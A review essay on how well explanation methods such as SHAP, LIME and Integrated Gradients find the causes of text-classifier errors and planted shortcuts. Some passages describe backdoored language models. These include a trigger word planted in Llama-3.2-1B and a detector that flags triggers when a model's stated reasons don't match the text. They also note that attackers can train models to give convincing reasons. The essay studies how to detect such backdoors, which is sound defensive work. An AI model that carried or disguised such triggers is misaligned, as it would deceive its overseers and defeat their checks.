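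These findings are plausible, but they come from cases the researchers selected, favoring confident predictions. They don't say how many errors they examined, so it's unclear how many of the 118 false positives are explained by single trigger words. The only individual Integrated Gradients scores in the paper are for a correctly classified harmless comment, where the top words were "away", "war" and "to". If the method's scores are just as scattered on correct predictions, scattered scores on a missed comment reveal little about the error.

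The labels need checking here too. Each comment in the dataset has a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic. Some of the 118 false positives may have scored 0.49. Sorting the errors by this score before computing attributions would separate disputed comments from clear mistakes.

### Misogynous tweets

*Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) used explanations of single errors to look for wider faults in BERT classifiers. One classifier labelled "You are a smart woman" misogynous. The researchers compared the results of four explanation methods with how much the probability of "misogynous" changed when they removed each word. One of the methods, SOC, is a form of occlusion that also varies the neighbouring words.

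| Word | Change when removed | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.00 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | −0.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.48 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

SHAP and SOC clearly identify "woman". The gradient barely separates it from "smart", and Integrated Gradients gives "woman" a negative score, probably because of the baseline. The five Integrated Gradients scores add up to a negative number, so the classifier must have given the baseline an even higher misogyny score than the sentence, unless BERT's special tokens made up the difference.

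Attanasio and colleagues examined a tweet that used a sexist slur against a boy. Annotators had not marked it as misogynous, but the classifier had, and every explanation method gave a positive score to at least part of the slur. Among all test tweets containing that slur, the classifier flagged 93% of the harmless ones, compared with 49% of harmless tweets overall. This shows that the suspected problem extends beyond one tweet, but it doesn't prove that the slur caused every false alarm, since tweets containing it may have other things in common.

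*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes a similar check on a detector of machine-written text that was a random forest rather than a transformer. SHAP ranked paragraph count and compressibility as the most important features. The researchers then compared both features across correct and incorrect predictions for all 10,000 test texts. By contrast, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of phishing detection, the researchers examined SHAP explanations by hand and only suggested pooling them over thousands of failures.

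In an Italian example from Attanasio and colleagues, a single phrase caused a classifier to miss a misogynous text. The text began with a two-word swearing phrase that isn't misogynous in itself, followed by a crude remark about a woman. The classifier gave "misogynous" a probability of only 0.03. Removing the first word raised it to 0.97, and removing only the second raised it by 0.80. SHAP gave the first word −0.69 and the second −0.01, so a developer reading only those scores would not have learned that the error depended on both words. Removing each word in turn revealed this in eight runs of the classifier.

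Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and SOC for misogyny classifiers and advise against relying on gradients or attention. Their test favours SOC because they judged faithfulness by removing words. They also discuss only a handful of examples, and the recommendation may not apply to other models. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, compared SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients on two older kinds of neural network. They removed the top-scoring words one by one and measured the average fall in the classifier's output. SHAP did best on the recurrent network, at 0.473 against 0.441 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients did best on the convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns, at 0.650 against 0.528 for SHAP. The comparison was uneven, because SHAP used only 100 altered copies of each article and LIME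 used about 1,000. Siwek and colleagues also did not analyse misclassified articles separately, so it is unclear whether the same method would best explain errors.

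## Do explanations find a cause that is known in advance?

When a classifier mislabels a real comment, nobody has the correct explanation to check a method's output against. The usual substitutes are flawed. Measuring agreement with human annotators rewards explanations that seem plausible to people, whether or not they are correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that deletion tests have the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two features is enough for a prediction, the test counts the one it removes first as useless.

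Researchers create the cause themselves so that they know it in advance. They insert a token that determines the label into the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an explanation method ranks the token first.

### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for text classifiers:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that decides the label.
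2. Copy some real training texts, insert the shortcut and label each copy by the rule. Make a test set in the same way, so that every text in it contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone. They should do about equally well on the ordinary test set.
4. Run both on the planted test set. The first should score close to 100% and the second about 50%, which is chance.
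5. Explain the first model's predictions on the planted test set.
6. Check how near the top of each explanation the planted tokens come.

Step 4 makes the cause known. The second model scores 50%, which shows that the other words don't help predict the planted labels, so the first model must be using the planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, one made-up token means label 0 and another means label 1. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the third, two tokens both appear and their order determines the label. In a blog post, Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate the third type with "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If only "zeroa" is present, the sentence keeps its positive label.

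The two-token types matter because many real shortcuts need several tokens together, such as "3 out of 10" in a bad review. For these types, the researchers also put single planted tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model couldn't predict the label just by detecting a strange token.

They used short sentences from film reviews (about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. On each dataset they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network. Every model trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on its planted test set, while those trained on the original data scored 50%.

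### Which methods found the planted tokens

The main measure was precision, which for a two-token shortcut is the share of its tokens that appear among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table shows averages over the three datasets, with one of the better settings for Integrated Gradients and LIME.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
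|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

On BERT, one of the simplest methods, taking the norm of each token's gradient, worked best. The norm doesn't show whether a token counted for or against the prediction, but this test only measures whether a method finds the tokens that mattered. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm gave much worse results. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, had found planted tokens in film reviews only 12% to 13% of the time.

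The norm did much worse on the LSTM than on BERT, perhaps because direct connections between BERT's layers make its gradients less noisy. LIME, the only model-agnostic method in the comparison, did reasonably well on both models.

A second measure, mean rank, was how far down the list a developer would have to read to find every planted token. For the gradient norm on BERT, it was 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs, the best possible values. On full film reviews with the token-in-context shortcut, LIME's precision was 0.77 but its mean rank was 97. LIME must often have ranked one token near the top and the other far down, so a developer who read only the top five words would have found half of the rule.

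#### The settings matter

The precision of Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For ordered pairs in short film-review sentences, its precision on BERT was 0.71 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with padding tokens. Explaining probabilities instead of logits also lowered precision, from 0.70 to 0.28 for single tokens in Wikipedia comments, even with the mask baseline. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

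With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients had the same precision on BERT as Input × Gradient. BERT's first normalisation layer may explain this, since it would undo most of the shrinking of the input towards zero.

On BERT, increasing the number of altered copies LIME used from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision for single tokens in Wikipedia comments from 0.67 to 0.98, and going to 3,000 added little. Replacing words with BERT's token for unknown words usually worked better than using the mask token. The researchers suspect the reason is that the classifier had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token, which fits the argument by Hase and colleagues about unfamiliar inputs.

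The poor results of Input × Gradient on BERT seem to come largely from scores with the wrong sign. When a single token was planted in full film reviews, the method ranked it first in 59% of cases, but its mean rank was 106. In the other 41%, its average rank must have been about 257. A random ranking averaged about 120, which implies reviews of roughly 240 tokens, so in those cases the planted token was probably close to last. The method apparently gave the token a large score but often with the wrong sign. Developers who use a signed gradient method on BERT should therefore check the bottom of the ranking as well as the top.

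These results come from a single training run per model, and the study didn't test SHAP, occlusion or attention. They are a good reason to try the gradient norm on a BERT classifier, but only weak evidence about which method to choose for any other model.

### Ordinary words as planted shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues tested attention, and planted ordinary words instead of made-up tokens. To make these words the only useful signal, they first gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so the original content couldn't predict the labels. Then they replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in the others. Any accuracy well above 50% had to come from the articles.

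An LSTM with an attention layer reached more than 97%. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. A developer looking at the attention weights would have had little reason to suspect the articles.

In a second experiment, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. When the useful articles came second, they received 12.0% of the attention and the useless ones 12.6%. When the useful articles came first, they received 15.9% on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 points. Whether a model's attention pointed to the cause could therefore vary between runs of the same training procedure.

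Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all the attention to fall on articles. This standard is strict because the vector at "beer" can carry information from the article before it, so attention to "beer" might reflect that article. Even so, a developer who relied on the weights would look at the wrong word.

Newer evidence on transformers is somewhat more favourable. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a text contains a planted trigger, certain attention heads shift their attention to it, and attribution scores also shift. A developer who didn't know the trigger would first have to work out which heads to examine.

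Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. With one exception, the models selected the articles almost perfectly in the first experiment. In the second, they sometimes included useless articles while missing useful ones. This design ensures that unselected words have no direct effect on the label, but some of the selected words may have no effect either.

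In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used a more natural task with ordinary words. They rewrote 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions, for example by changing "She" and "her" in "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" to "He" and "his", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so a correct explanation should highlight them. The explanations' accuracy depended on how much of BERT the researchers had retrained, and retraining the embeddings particularly helped.

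This test instead checks whether an explanation highlights the words that carry information about the label, rather than the words that the model used. If BERT still links "heart" with women because of its earlier training, an explanation that highlights "heart" would score lower even though it reveals a real fault.

### Larger models

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model about ten times the size of BERT-base. The model was supposed to answer with one particular Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the rare word "Bumfuzzle". This is text generation, but it resembles classification because one word determines a fixed output.

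They trained two versions. The stronger one responded to the trigger more reliably but lost much of its general ability, falling to 8% on a test of school mathematics from about 50% for the original model. The milder one kept its ability. The score is roughly the share of positive attribution that fell on the trigger:

| Method | Stronger version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
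| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The methods ranked in the same order for both versions, and the model-agnostic methods did better than the only gradient method. This is partly due to the design of the test. The planted rule depends on one word, which suits occlusion because it removes one word at a time, and Integrated Gradients used only one baseline, an empty or white-space token. The comparison also left out the gradient norm, which did best on BERT. Still, these figures support starting with occlusion when a single word is the likely cause.

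The gap between the two columns is more worrying. In the model that still worked normally, even occlusion put only 8% of the attribution on the trigger.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested language models of about 7 billion parameters as classifiers, with planted triggers that the person checking the model didn't know. They asked each model for a label and a short reason, then measured how well the reason matched the text:

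D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the text, and G₂ measures the reason's similarity to the closest clause of the text. Suppose a trigger makes a model label a football report "business", and the model gives "discusses company earnings" as its reason. Few of those words occur in the report, so D is high. The method sends a prediction for review if its D is unusually high compared with the values for normal texts that got the same label.

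On all five datasets, this detector separated texts with triggers from normal ones better than every other detector in the comparison. Teofili and colleagues found self-explanations unreliable as accounts of a model's decision, but even an unfaithful explanation can help detect a trigger.

For debugging, the method is limited because it identifies suspicious predictions but not the words that caused them. It also works less well if an attacker trains the model to give convincing reasons, and the more compute-intensive checks that Liu and Zou added recovered only part of the lost signal. No attacker disguises an accidental shortcut, but the experiments used only deliberate ones, so it is unclear whether a shortcut like treating "gg" as toxic would produce equally odd reasons.

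### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Most of these tests check whether a method highlights a token the researcher already has in mind. A developer who suspects "gg" can run the same check on a few comments that contain it. Finding an unknown shortcut is harder, because the developer must first find a text that contains it and then recognise that the highlighted feature is a bad reason for the label. If 1% of comments contain the shortcut, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one.

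*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this harder case with classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on this shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

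The researchers tested four gradient-based attribution methods and compared the resulting maps on a scale of visual similarity, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. When the model relied on the tag and the image contained it, the maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 for similarity to an ideal explanation, which highlights only the tag. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

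If an image didn't contain the tag, the maps couldn't highlight it, and a developer could at best notice that they looked different from a normal model's maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this wouldn't reveal the fault, although their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, mostly within the range the researchers call weak. So the maps did change, but a developer usually has no normal model to compare with, and a changed map wouldn't identify the hospital tag as the cause.

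The methods also highlighted shortcuts that the model didn't use. On images with a tag, the maps of normal models had similarity scores of 0.41 to 0.81 with the tag-only explanation. For dog breeds, plain gradients were closer to that explanation when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model relied on it.

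Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and nobody had warned them about it, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept that the user names affects a class, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

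#### How far this applies to text

A planted word is like the hospital tag, but probably easier to notice, since a list of top words is easier to read than a heat map. Text also has equivalents of the blurred background, such as length, style and grammar. In an example from *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Integrated Gradients concentrated its scores on the planted token "cf", but spread them over a whole region when the planted cue was the length of the text. Bastings and colleagues left out such cues because scores for individual tokens are a poor way to show them.

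Input attribution cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image classifier that learned to associate a red square with sheep and then misclassified an image without a square. Attribution for that image could not reveal the cause, but a search for the most influential training images found sheep with squares. Similarly, a text classifier that has learned to associate "gg" at the end of a comment with toxicity might miss a toxic comment that lacks it, and no word in that comment would reveal the reason.

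There is less evidence on false alarms in text. Bastings and colleagues scored explanations only for texts in which the planted tokens decided the label, so their results don't show how often the gradient norm also picks out an odd token that the model ignores. Texts with "zeroa" as the only planted token would be a simple control, because the token has no effect there. If a method still ranked it first, a developer should trust the method less.

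Methods designed to find unknown shortcuts therefore need a separate test of whether the model uses what they find. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that includes this test.

### Are planted shortcuts too crude?

A token like "zeroa" is easier to find than most real shortcuts because it has no other meaning and, in the simplest tests, predicts the label perfectly. A word like "biopsy" in a medical classifier is often legitimate evidence, and its influence mixes with that of the words around it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how people collect data. Planted tokens resemble the second kind, which includes "gg" in comments from one gaming forum. They are a poor model of swear words, which really are more common in toxic comments.

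The results for Llama support this objection, since scores were high only for the version that had been heavily trained to rely on the trigger. A method that finds a planted token may therefore still miss a real shortcut.

But failure is still informative, because a method that misses an obvious cause is unlikely to find a subtle one. Some evidence also suggests that planted tests predict which methods find real shortcuts. In Ebert and colleagues' study of film reviews, the gradient norm found the numerical ratings that BERT relied on, while Integrated Gradients did poorly, as it did on planted tokens. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which planted actors' names in reviews, describes a method that also picked out "10" in a review ending "4/10".

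More realistic shortcuts also make it harder to know the right answer. In image experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, so when r was above 0.5 the original content still helped predict the label. A nearly perfect classifier could then combine the content with the planted feature, and no single division of credit between them was correct. The researchers used Shapley values to calculate the only available benchmark, a minimum share of 1.5 − r for the planted feature. At r = 0.5 the planted feature should get all the credit, but at r = 0.8 any share of at least 70% is acceptable.

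Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training another model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature. For a toxicity classifier, a developer could add an ordinary sign-off to comments from the same forum and train the same type of model on them. This requires an extra training run, but it tests the method on the developer's own type of model and texts. That matters because the best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM.

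## How much do explanations change with the method, the model and the task?

Developers often find that explanations conflict on ordinary texts, where the correct explanation is unknown. One tool may attribute the wrong label on the football comment to "sick" while another attributes it to "mate". The meaning of such a conflict depends on what changed between the two explanations.

If two methods explain the same prediction of the same model differently, either they measure different things or at least one is wrong. But one method can explain two models differently and be right about both, because the models may have used different words. Comparisons across tasks show whether a method that works on film reviews also works on tweets, but not which explanation of a particular text to believe.

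### Measuring agreement and faithfulness

Suppose two methods score the words of the football comment like this, with positive scores pushing towards "toxic":

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| sick | 1.60 | −1.50 |
| mate | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| goal | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| That | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k words with the largest scores, ignoring signs, that two methods share. For k = 3 it is 1 here, because both methods pick "sick", "mate" and "goal". However, the methods disagree about which way "sick" pushed the prediction. Sign agreement counts a shared word only if its signs match, so it is 2/3.

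Rank agreement is very strict because it counts a shared word only if it has the same position in both lists. If two lists are the same except that one has a new word at the top, which moves the other words down one place, rank agreement is 0.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the words. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. In the example, ranking by size, ρ is 0.83. It falls short of 1 only because of "was", "That" and "a", which hardly matter. In long texts such words dominate. If two explanations of a 100-word text have the same top five in the same order but rank the other 95 words at random, ρ averages only 0.14.

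All these measures compare explanations with each other, so they can't show whether an explanation is right. Removal measures compare an explanation with the classifier's behaviour. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only the top words are kept. If the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.82 for the whole comment, 0.30 without "sick" and "mate", and 0.78 for "sick mate" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.52 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.04 (lower is better). Both measures run the classifier on unnatural texts, and comprehensiveness undervalues words that duplicate each other. They also don't measure whether methods agree. If removing either of two words lowers the confidence by 0.3, a method that picks one and a method that picks the other get the same comprehensiveness score, even though their explanations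 don't overlap.

Removal measures can also contradict one another. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present a software tool that applies eight explanation methods to a classifier and grades them. They tried it on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer. Two of the removal measures are "soft", meaning they hide part of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's score instead of removing whole words. The other two track how the classifier's performance falls as more of the highest-scoring words are removed.

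| Method | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | Masking curve (lower is better) | Dropping curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.956 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.488 | 0.920 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.508 | 0.891 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | 0.882 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 |

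The paper calls DeepLIFT, which traces differences in activations back to the words, the most faithful method, particularly on the soft measures. In its results, however, plain gradients ranked first on both soft measures, LIME ranked first on the masking curve, and DeepLIFT ranked first only on the dropping curve, where plain gradients ranked last of the eight methods.

The soft measures may favour gradients for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. The two methods with the highest soft comprehensiveness, gradients and a version of SHAP that includes interactions, also spread their scores most evenly over the words. Even scores probably hide more of the text in total, which would lower the classifier's confidence even if the method ranked the words badly.

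### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Their text experiment used an LSTM that sorts news items into four topics. They explained its predictions for 7,600 items with LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, then compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of the words in an average item.

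For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. A rank agreement of 0.1 means that about one word in 11 had exactly the same position in both lists, but the lists could still share many words. The paper therefore overstates the disagreement when it interprets this result as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words. Plain gradients and Input × Gradient shared 61% of their top words, whereas two random lists of 11 from 44 words would share 25% on average.

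Rank correlations were high among the gradient methods. They were between 0.4 and 0.6 for LIME with the other methods, and only between 0.2 and 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. The two model-agnostic methods therefore did not form a separate group. The results might differ on a transformer, which the study did not include.

Agreement between methods also depends on the unit they score. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions of photographs. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Scoring phrases instead of tokens might similarly raise agreement on text, without making any explanation more accurate.

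#### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the sizes of scores from different methods aren't comparable, so they looked at the top words, their order and their signs.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from seven tabular features. When the explanations disagreed, they picked Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and Input × Gradient 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide for debugging because people who rely on it favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

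Fourteen participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86% for arbitrary rules or uncertainty is 12 of these 14 people, so it is a weak estimate of what practitioners do in general.

#### SHAP and attention weights

Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, used a removal measure to compare two methods on four transformers. They fine-tuned each model to judge the sentiment of film reviews and, separately, to detect hate speech in tweets. They then masked the five top-scoring tokens in each of 200 texts per task. The table shows the average change in confidence, in percentage points:

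| Model | Reviews, SHAP | Reviews, attention | Tweets, SHAP | Tweets, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP also did better with one or three masked tokens, so it outperformed attention in all 24 comparisons. This is fairly good evidence for preferring SHAP to last-layer attention, though the test suits SHAP because both work by hiding tokens. The measure counts rises in confidence as well as falls, and the study gives no figures for masking random tokens, so it is unclear how much better than chance attention did.

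The models rank in the same order under both methods. That would happen even if DeBERTa only reacted more strongly to missing words, so the table doesn't show that SHAP explains DeBERTa better than DistilBERT.

The study's agreement figures are harder to use. Firmawan and Darnoto define consistency as the rank correlation between SHAP and attention on 50 neutral sentences, which should give one number per model and task, but they report separate numbers for the two methods. For BERT, these are 0.61 for SHAP and 0.44 for attention.

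### One method on different models

After repairing and retraining a classifier, a developer will want to know whether the repair changed its explanations. To tell, the developer needs to know how much the explanations vary between training runs that differ only by chance.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) describes an experiment on this, with four types of transformer and four datasets. Each pair of models started from the same pretrained encoder but had different random starting weights in the layers on top. After training, the two models gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. On those texts, the researchers measured the Jaccard overlap between the top quarter of the words in the two explanations. They also compared each trained model with an "untrained" version, whose top layers they had replaced with random ones. These are averages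 over the 16 combinations, out of 100:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

The paper argues that models that do the same thing should get the same explanations, and concludes that the methods fail. But two models can give the same labels and still respond differently when a word changes, and their explanations should then differ. The lists also overlap more than a Jaccard index of 68 seems to suggest. They share about four fifths of their words, and random lists would have an index of about 14.

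The last column is more worrying for gradient methods. With SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, randomizing the top layers changed the explanations only slightly more than using different starting weights did, and with gradient norms it changed them no more. However, the "untrained" model kept the trained model's encoder, and both models' gradients pass through it. The result suggests that gradient norms depend mostly on the encoder and reveal little about what the top layers do with its output. Kernel SHAP, which uses only outputs, did distinguish the trained model from the "untrained" one.

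The researchers also hid words in order of importance until the label changed. For BERT on short film-review sentences, this took 22% of the tokens with Kernel SHAP, 38% with Integrated Gradients, 50% with gradient norms and 61% in random order. Every method also beat random order on the "untrained" models. A faithful method should do this, because a classifier with random top layers still responds to some words more than others, though the paper treats the result as another failure. A good removal score therefore does not show whether the classifier learned anything sensible.

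The overlaps give developers a rough idea of how much the top words vary by chance. If about a fifth of them change when only the random starting weights do, then "mate" dropping off the list after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Retraining once without the repair would show how much the list changes anyway.

#### Different kinds of model

Explanations may differ more between models of different kinds, although the largest study of this uses tabular data instead of text. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study compared the SHAP scores of every pair of models on the 9,351 cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a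 tree-based model and the logistic regression.

Part of that gap may arise because the study used two versions of SHAP, an exact, tree-specific one for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to all the models on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but using one method for every model may also have narrowed the gap.

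Thackshanaramana relies most on a controlled experiment with XGBoost, a tree-based method. Two XGBoost runs with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two runs probably produced the same model. If so, the perfect correlation doesn't show how much two different tree-based models would agree.

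Of the models the study compared, small neural networks are the most similar to text classifiers. The correlation between explanations from pairs of these networks averaged 0.55, and 34.4% of the comparisons fell below 0.5, a far larger share than for pairs of trees or pairs of linear models. Fine-tuned transformers, which the study did not test, might agree more because they usually start from the same pretrained weights instead of random ones.

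### One method on different tasks

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, varied the method, the architecture and the task together. They trained BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and judging the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. They graded each explanation method on five properties:

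- agreement with words that people had marked as important
- how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence
- faithfulness, as the area under a performance curve while the top 10%, 20% and so on of the words are masked
- whether models that process a text similarly get similar explanations
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations

When scores were averaged over the five properties, a gradient method ranked first in seven of the nine combinations of task and architecture, and LIME ranked first in the other two. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are best overall.

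The average can mislead a debugger, because it mixes faithfulness with other qualities. LIME had the best average for the CNN on tweets, yet its faithfulness score there was the worst of all the methods. These are some of the faithfulness scores, where lower is better:

| Method | BERT, sentence pairs | BERT, film reviews | BERT, tweets | CNN, tweets | LSTM, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
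| Gradient, norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 37.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 48.7 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 |
| Input × Gradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 48.7 |
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 | – | – |

The gradient norms clearly beat random order on sentence pairs and tweets, but with BERT they were no better than random on film reviews. These reviews averaged 835 tokens, more than BERT can process at once, and the test set had only 199 of them, so the scores varied by about nine points between training runs. The overall result therefore gives developers little reason to trust gradient norms on long reviews.

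The way the numbers in each embedding were combined mattered as much as the choice of explanation method. For BERT on sentence pairs, Input × Gradient scored 37.1 with the norm and 57.0 with the mean, which is slightly worse than random.

On film reviews, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values scored 10 to 20 points worse than random order, as if their rankings were partly reversed. Even a useless ranking should score about the same as random order, and occlusion should have had an advantage, since the test also removes words. One possible reason for the low scores is that occlusion replaced words with a zero value while the test used the mask token. Until somebody explains the pattern, it is weak evidence against perturbation methods.

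In the 2021 experiments with random starting weights, Kernel SHAP instead did better than every gradient method. But these experiments used a different measure, which removed words only until the label changed. A gradient norm has no sign, so removing words by gradient norm also removes those that count against the label, which delays the change. Neither study therefore shows which family of methods is more faithful.

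Scores for different architectures are also hard to compare. On film reviews, gradient norms scored about 36 for the LSTM and 49 for BERT. But with no words removed, the LSTM's F1 was only 0.57, compared with 0.86 for BERT, so its curve started much lower.

#### Groups of texts within a task

Explanation quality can also differ between groups of texts for the same classifier. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of sentences about men and women, using five language models, six explanation methods and seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and stability. The tasks were identifying the gender in a sentence, detecting stereotypes and predicting reoffending from short descriptions.

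Scores differed significantly between the genders in 72.4% of 5,040 tests, and in 54.8% the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a small effect. The share of differences this large varied little between methods, from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for a variant that multiplies its scores by the input. It varied much more with the task and the measure. With the soft removal measures, differences were significant in over 95% of runs when gender was the label, but in under 40% for reoffending and under 20% for stereotypes. With ordinary removal measures, they were significant in 63% of runs for reoffending and 71.5% for stereotypes.

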